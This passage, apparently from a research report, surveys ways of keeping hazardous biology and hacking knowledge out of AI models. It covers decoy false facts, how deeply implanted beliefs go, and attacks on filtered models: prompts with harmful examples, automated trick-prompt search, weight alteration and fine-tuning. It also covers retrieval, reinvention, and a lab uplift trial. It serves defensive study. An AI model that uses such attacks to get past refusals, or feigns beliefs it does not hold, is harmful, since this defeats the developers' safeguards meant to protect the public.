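The researchers mixed each version into the final stage of training. Under fine-tuning attacks, the decoys seemed to slow relearning slightly, but only on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests they made no difference or raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding decoys improved on filtering alone.

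Before any attack, the decoys could do little to lower the score, because the strongly filtered model already did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. Learning a false answer cannot lower the score much further unless that answer happens to be one of the options.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. One is that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the exam. The subtle version could have done this easily, because it left basic biology intact. The other is that the language model rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods were inconsistent. If twenty papers give the same true temperature, for example, their rewrites may give twenty different false ones, and a model trained on them has no single falsehood to learn. Wang and colleagues avoided this by basing every document on one description.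 Their experience with the bug also suggests that contradictory documents work badly.

O'Brien's group also tried decoys on the small models that another group had trained, some with a filter for toxic text and some without. This time the decoys were replies to harmful requests, rewritten so that the assistant complied but gave wrong instructions. A language model then scored each model's answers to new harmful requests, with higher scores being worse.

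| Attack | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with decoys | Filtered model | Filtered model with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Automated search for a trick prompt | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Altering the model's internal numbers | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

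The decoys clearly helped in only one case, when the prompt to the ordinary model contained examples of harmful answers. Without any attack, they raised the filtered model's score from 0 to 0.27, probably because they taught the model to comply as well as to be wrong. That score may overstate the harm, since the grader considered specificity as well as correctness, and the researchers wanted detailed wrong answers. The worst result for open-weight models is in the last row, where the models with decoys were at least as harmful after fine-tuning as the ones without.

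These failures do not contradict the earlier trial. Wang and colleagues gave a model a consistent false account of something it already knew, then checked whether it answered with the true or the false version. O'Brien's group gave inconsistent falsehoods to models that knew little about the subject, and mostly measured exam scores. Neither group tested a large, consistent set of decoys on a filtered model.

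### How deep the false belief goes

An attacker may argue with a model, ask it to reason step by step or look inside it, so a decoy has to survive more than direct questions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out to measure how deeply a model holds an implanted belief. They used synthetic document finetuning to implant 24 falsehoods, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. The falsehoods fell into four groups:

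- invented events from after the model's training data ended;
- invented events from before then;
- technical claims that sound right but are wrong, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity.

The researchers first checked whether the model used a falsehood when the prompt didn't mention it. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Oven temperature affects the budget only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. In such tasks, models generally used the falsehoods, except for some of the least plausible ones.

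The researchers then tested whether the beliefs would survive pressure. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the falsehood, and had a second model argue against the claim over four rounds. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. When a model was told the falsehood in its instructions instead of being trained on it, it usually abandoned the belief under pressure.

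Longer reasoning made little difference either. The researchers implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. They stopped there because the model had begun to repeat itself. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Newer models can reason usefully for far longer, so this result may not hold for them.

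The researchers also used probes to look inside the models. A probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. One kind of probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

A stricter probe was much better at catching the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, then trained probes to separate true claims from false ones, including implanted ones. They tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. If each group had five claims, the probes missed eight of the 20 falsehoods.

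None of the technical falsehoods did. This is a problem for decoys about weapons, which would mostly be technical claims and not invented news.

A probe might identify a falsehood even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that style. An attacker could still use a probe to find the decoys without knowing why it works.

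### Sorting true from false

Fabien Roger, who worked on the Anthropic trial and the earlier unlearning test with Deeb, proposed a stricter standard. Researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, then fine-tune it to tell true from false using 50 of them. If the model could then tell the other 50 from true facts, its weights would still contain information that distinguishes the two.

The reasoning is the same as in the Deeb and Roger test. Roger doubted that testing ordinary answers is reliable for powerful models that may detect they are being tested, but fine-tuning needs few examples to get a model to use its full ability. Roger expected the models in Anthropic's trial to fail.

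A low score would need careful interpretation, because a test with 50 falsehoods and 50 truths could easily miss a model that recognises one decoy in five. On a test of that size, a model that only guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If a model recognises a fifth of the statements and guesses the rest, it will average $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, or 60%, which is still within that range.

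A model that spots every decoy may still be unable to give the correct information. If the developer filtered the subject out of the training data first, the weights may not contain that information. But if the decoys only cover up what the model learned in pretraining, identifying them could help an attacker recover that knowledge. The attacker would need some true facts to start with, but someone who knows part of the field has those.

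The strict probes in *Believe It or Not* are the published test most similar to Roger's. The technical falsehoods failed the probe test, even though it is easier to pass than Roger's, because fine-tuning the whole model could find differences that a probe misses.

No result published in 2026 appears to meet Roger's standard. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different test. They fine-tuned small models, with about 7 or 8 billion weights, to accept any claim placed in a marked slot in their instructions. After training on 10,000 claims, the main model acted on new false claims in simple questions, without mentioning their source, 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training.

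To see whether the model privately treated the claims as false, Sutradhar and Roger translated its internal activity into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared no more strongly than when the model recalled true facts. The result was similar for models trained on a single falsehood with the usual method. This is encouraging, but the test measures only one sign of disbelief, while a model trained to sort true claims from false ones could use any difference between them.

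Other work suggests that a model trained on falsehoods can retain the truth. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined models trained on misinformation after pretraining. Patching the models' internal activity partly reversed the change, restoring up to 56.8% of the altered beliefs. The falsehoods also carried over imperfectly between languages, so an attacker might recover some of the truth by asking in a different language.

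It is also unclear why synthetic document finetuning works so well. *Negation neglect* describes models that fail to learn negations from their training text. One reader inferred from such findings that implanting false beliefs works for somewhat surprising reasons, and is therefore less likely to keep working. If a model absorbs a claim partly because it pays too little attention to signs that the claim is false, a model that reads more carefully may not absorb it. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked at least as well on larger models, but they could test only models available in 2025.

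### Whether to lie to a model

When Anthropic published its trial, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit called the technique broadly a bad idea. Kulveit argued that deliberately misleading models would set them against their developers and make them more paranoid and distressed, and that the approach would be brittle. Communist Party members in the Soviet Union learned the claims in the newspaper *Pravda* and repeated them when appropriate, but Kulveit doubted that the members believed them. A model might likewise learn to repeat decoys without believing them.

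Sam Marks, who had proposed the Anthropic project, agreed with the first two worries for widely used models, but not for models kept in the laboratory. Marks thought disclosure would remove most of the harm. A virology teacher could announce on the first day that the course contains some false information to thwart any student who wants to make a weapon. Marks expected most people to find this acceptable, and students to keep trusting the teacher about everything else. Wang and colleagues similarly advise developers to tell a widely used model that it was trained this way, without revealing which facts are false, and to tell the public too.

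Disclosure did not reassure Kulveit. Models already meet lies on the web and in users' messages, but fine-tuning is one of the few ways a developer can give a model information it should be able to trust. Kulveit replied, crediting AI models with most of the writing in that passage, that admitting to lies in fine-tuning would show the model that even this channel was corrupt. Kulveit also doubted that developers could lie only to research models, because experiments often imitate real use and a model in real use may suspect that it is in an experiment. Marks conceded that this point might be right but was unsure how much it mattered.

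Marks and Kulveit agreed that experiments were needed to settle whether the beliefs are brittle. Marks pointed out that Anthropic's models still gave the false answers after researchers told them about the technique and asked for the truth. Kulveit replied that developers have trained models to make doubtful claims about themselves, such as that they have no goals, and that users can sometimes lead the models to question those claims. The later results support Marks on plausible falsehoods and Kulveit on implausible ones. They do not show whether decoys make a model distrust its developer, which may be the more serious objection.

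Disclosure has a drawback that neither of them discussed. An attacker who learns that a model contains decoys has more reason to check its answers, just as a government that suspects a fake has more reason to test a weapon design. The decoys waste little of the attacker's time if the answers are easy to check. If checking is hard, disclosure might even help the developer, because the attacker can no longer rely on any answer about the subject, even a true one.

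### Wrong answers for honest users

Decoys also mislead people who have good reasons to ask. The subtly altered papers in *Deep Ignorance* contained false information about how diseases develop and spread, and about laboratory procedures, all subjects that doctors and vaccine researchers need to understand. A filtered model may give an honest user a visibly confused answer, but a model trained on decoys can give a false answer that is fluent and persuasive. In an example from Sutradhar and Roger, a model cited a made-up authority for a false claim and called the true account outdated.

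Refusals can limit this harm. Anthropic's trained models gave false instructions only after someone got past their refusals, which few honest users would try to do. But refusals protect honest users only if the falsehoods stay within topics the model refuses to discuss.

The evidence on whether false training damages a model's other knowledge is mixed. In Anthropic's trial, the models with false information about the poison and the drug did no worse on a college chemistry test. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that, in a model with 3 billion weights, false training also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights kept its unrelated beliefs more reliably, but the falsehood did not always spread to closely related claims. A developer has to avoid changing unrelated beliefs while still making the falsehood spread to related ones,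 or the model will contradict itself. If cake batter really needed frozen butter, for example, advice on storing ingredients would change too.

General exams can miss this kind of damage. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including famous fictional places such as Hogwarts and made-up names the models had never seen. Models trained on a single falsehood with the usual method became worse at telling real from fictional, although their scores on three general exams barely changed. *Layer of Truth* likewise found that misinformation damaged commonsense reasoning without a broad collapse in performance.

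Open-weight models carry a further risk, because people can easily remove refusals and often have honest reasons to adapt a model. A hospital that fine-tunes one for medical research could end up with a model that repeats the falsehoods, and it might never have seen the developer's warning.

Posting decoys on the public web might reach models whose developers would never agree to use them, but it would spread the harm much further, because the decoys would also mislead human readers and nobody could reliably withdraw them later. They would mostly reach models whose developers do not filter their training data, since a filter that recognises hazardous biology by its vocabulary would probably discard the decoys along with the real papers.

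## Looking it up or working it out

Filtering and unlearning are meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, but a model can also use text it reads later. Many models can search the web, and anyone running an open-weight model can paste in a document. A model that never learned to make hollandaise can explain the recipe if given a cookbook, and a capable one might work out the recipe without it.

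### An open-book exam

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use text supplied to it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from their collection of hazardous biology papers. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could already answer, but that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the exam both "closed-book", without the abstracts, and "open-book", with them.

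The filtered models did well on the open-book version because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read, which the developer wants to keep. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal response to a subject, often stopped models from using an answer even when the prompt contained it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also protected it better against prompts that contained worked examples.

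No defence held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text, probably because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can read normally. Anyone with the weights can do both, so combining filtering with circuit breaking mainly protects against people who use a model without modifying it.

The exam was easy by design, since each abstract contained the answer. Someone planning real harm would have to deal with papers that disagree, leave out steps and assume years of training. The test shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from reading about a hazardous subject, but not that a filtered model could turn papers into a workable plan. A model with no background in the subject might misread the papers much as a novice would.

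### What a search engine leaves undone

O'Brien's group at first played down this weakness, arguing that a person can search without the model's help. That argument is strongest when someone needs a single fact from a public page.

O'Brien abandoned it after finding how much AI agents helped with his own work. He said he had judged the danger by the chatbots of summer 2025. Those mostly answered one question at a time and left the rest of the work to the user. A search engine likewise only finds documents, and someone still has to understand them, reconcile them, apply them to the case at hand and work out why a first attempt failed. Agents can now do much of this.

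His experience is better evidence about hacking than about biology, because an agent can do an entire programming job on a computer, but biology still requires someone to do laboratory work.

*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) trains small reasoning models to recognize when they lack a fact and ask an outside assistant a short question about it. Each question carries a penalty, so the model should ask only if the answer would change what it does next. Such a model can get a single missing fact fairly easily, but a whole missing subject is harder to fill in because the model has to know enough to ask a useful question.

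Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model may still help a developer who can monitor the model as it runs. Rathi and Radford expect that even a capable filtered model would have to reason at length about the subject, where an unfiltered model could simply recall the answer. The longer reasoning gives automatic monitors more text to examine, which should make trick prompts easier to catch. This benefit disappears when people run the model on their own machines.

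### A library for trusted users

O'Brien's group pointed out that a closed service could make use of the same weakness. The developer filters a hazardous subject out of the model's training data and keeps the removed material in a separate library. The service lets the model consult the library only when the question comes from someone whose identity it has verified, such as a vaccine researcher.

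The developer would need only one model, with no removable modules and no second round of training for trusted users. The developer could also correct or withdraw documents without retraining the model, and record who consulted each one. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the library.

The library would be an attractive target because it would hold the material that the filter had removed, all in one place. Untrusted users could also paste in hazardous text found elsewhere, so the service would still need to monitor conversations. The open-book exam tested only whether models could find an answer in a short passage. A researcher may need a model that has learned the whole field, and a filtered model with a library might be a poor substitute.

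### Facts that the training text only implies

A model may also infer a missing fact from what remains in its training data. In an early demonstration, *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five real cities invented names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of how far each was from other cities. One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. None of the statements gave the five cities' real names, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away from them, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

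After fine-tuning the model on about 5,000 such statements per city, the researchers asked it what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The model often answered correctly that it was Paris, without reasoning step by step. In other tests, models worked out how biased a coin was from single tosses and described a mathematical function from examples of its output. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in a prompt and didn't let the model reason step by step, it did worse than after fine-tuning.

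The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complex patterns, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The city test was also easier than recovering a filtered fact, because GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and only had to recognise it under another name. A properly filtered model would not know the missing fact under any name.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. Both studies imply that developers may not be able to keep a fact out of a model by deleting every sentence that states it. If a filter removed every recipe for hollandaise but kept thousands of restaurant reviews, menus and complaints about split sauces, a model might still work out most of the recipe.

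### Reinventing what a model has forgotten

A harder test is to remove an idea from a model and see whether the model can reinvent it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 classic algorithms, step-by-step methods for tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network. Taking one algorithm at a time, they used unlearning to make small models stop recalling it, then gave the models programming problems that needed it. The models could run their code, and after a failed attempt each got feedback from a copy of itself.

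Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion weights), without long reasoning | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion weights), with long reasoning | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 (12 billion weights), with long reasoning | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

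Without hints, the models recovered only 11 of the 20 algorithms between them. They often recovered simple ones, but never any of the six that a programming site rates as hardest. Before unlearning, the two models with long reasoning could solve almost all the problems.

One of the nine was Strassen's algorithm, a way to multiply tables of numbers with fewer steps than the method taught in school. Gemma never found it, even with a general hint, but succeeded in 88% of attempts when given the steps in words. Withholding an idea therefore kept these models from using it, but only until someone described it to them.

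Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as a rough upper limit on reinvention, since unlearning may leave traces that the model can draw on. But some failures may have occurred because unlearning disrupted the model's usual way of reaching an answer, not because the model lacked knowledge. In a separate test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and only stopped models from writing an algorithm's name. Success fell by 19–39%, even though the models still had all their knowledge.

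Levine, Duvenaud and Radford avoided the problem of leftover traces by training on old text. Their model talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026), has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, which should contain no descriptions of digital computers. They showed it a few short programs in a modern programming language and asked it to write others, with 100 tries at each.

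The model trained on old text solved only problems that needed a single simple line of code or a small change to an example. In its best-known success, it reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. A model of the same design trained on the modern web did far better, although the old-text models improved slowly as they grew larger.

This is a harder test than a filtered model would face, because talkie lacks nearly a century of related science as well as programming. The model also shows how hard it is to withhold anything completely. Some later text got past the researchers' filter, so talkie knows about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany.

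Other researchers use a model's training cut-off as a ready-made filter, since the model can't have been trained on papers published afterwards. In *InquiTree* (2026), AI agents struggled with research problems taken from such papers. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict later results and reached the conclusion stated in its title. *InquiTree* tested models available by December 2025, so its results are about a year behind the leading models.

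### Discovery in 2026

By late 2026 the strongest models were finding things nobody had written down. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

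The AI Security Institute reported similar progress in hacking in December. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Both models did original security research to find a way in, since the testers had not planted one. The conditions favoured the attacker because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

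These results make it risky to assume that a capable model won't work out a fact just because the fact was missing from its training data. The models in Zhao's experiment were tiny by comparison. A filtered model would have one advantage over the models that found the proofs, because its user may know that an answer exists and roughly what it looks like, as the Livermore physicists did. But the models that found the proofs could draw on the published mathematics around the problem, while a broad filter removes much of the material around a hazardous fact.

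These results all come from closed-weight models. O'Brien's group estimated in 2025 that open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so models that anyone can download may gain a similar ability fairly soon.

Mathematics and software have something that biology mostly lacks, which is a quick way for the model to check its own work. Suppose a model's proposed solution is right once in a thousand tries, and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

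$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single try is right. With 3,000 tries it is about 95%. If a computer can check a try in one minute, a hundred computers can check all 3,000 in half an hour. If each check takes a week at a laboratory bench, one bench needs 58 years. And without any check, the model has 3,000 candidates and no way to tell which one works.

A proof-checking program can accept or reject a proof without human help. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and a version that such a program could check was ready the next day. Hacking gives similarly clear feedback, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

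OpenAI makes the same distinction in describing its laboratory work with GPT-5. It says progress has been most visible where people can check ideas without physical experiments, whereas most advances in biology depend on running experiments and trying again. Computer predictions can replace some experiments, but often poorly. For example, the largest protein model in Maiwald's study ranked one set of viral mutations only a little better than chance. Reasoning is therefore more likely to fill gaps in a model's knowledge of hacking than of biology.

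### Novices in a laboratory

By 2025 models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. People need more than right answers to do laboratory work, so a group led by the research organisation Active Site tested whether the models helped them do it.

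Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

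The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together represent the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

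So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

Participants' accounts suggest that much of the difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Models often gave wrong answers when the task required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded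 a picture for a model to examine.

Unlike the Livermore physicists, who only had to design a bomb on paper, the novices had to make something work with their hands. Most of them failed, even with a stocked laboratory and the written information available.

If models with their safeguards off made little difference to what novices could finish in the trial, filtering biological knowledge out of those models in 2025 would have made little difference either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons. The trial suggests that the danger from novices working alone was probably smaller than the written tests implied.

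But the trial tested models that are now well out of date. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only in the final week. The models that hacked the simulated network in 2026 are several generations newer and can work through long tasks as agents. People have also had more practice using AI models.

Before the end of 2025, there were signs that AI could give novices more help. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues,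 because writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out, and their AI group also made more progress on the early steps.

We can't infer much about skilled people from either result. An expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so the same model may help an expert more than a novice. METR's account of the trial, written by one of the trial's senior authors, calls for studies of expert teams but warns that they will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

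The same author proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the written tests are still accurate. Each would test several models at once, because a trial takes far longer than the days or weeks companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. The proposal only works if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a trial goes badly, which it can't do for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.
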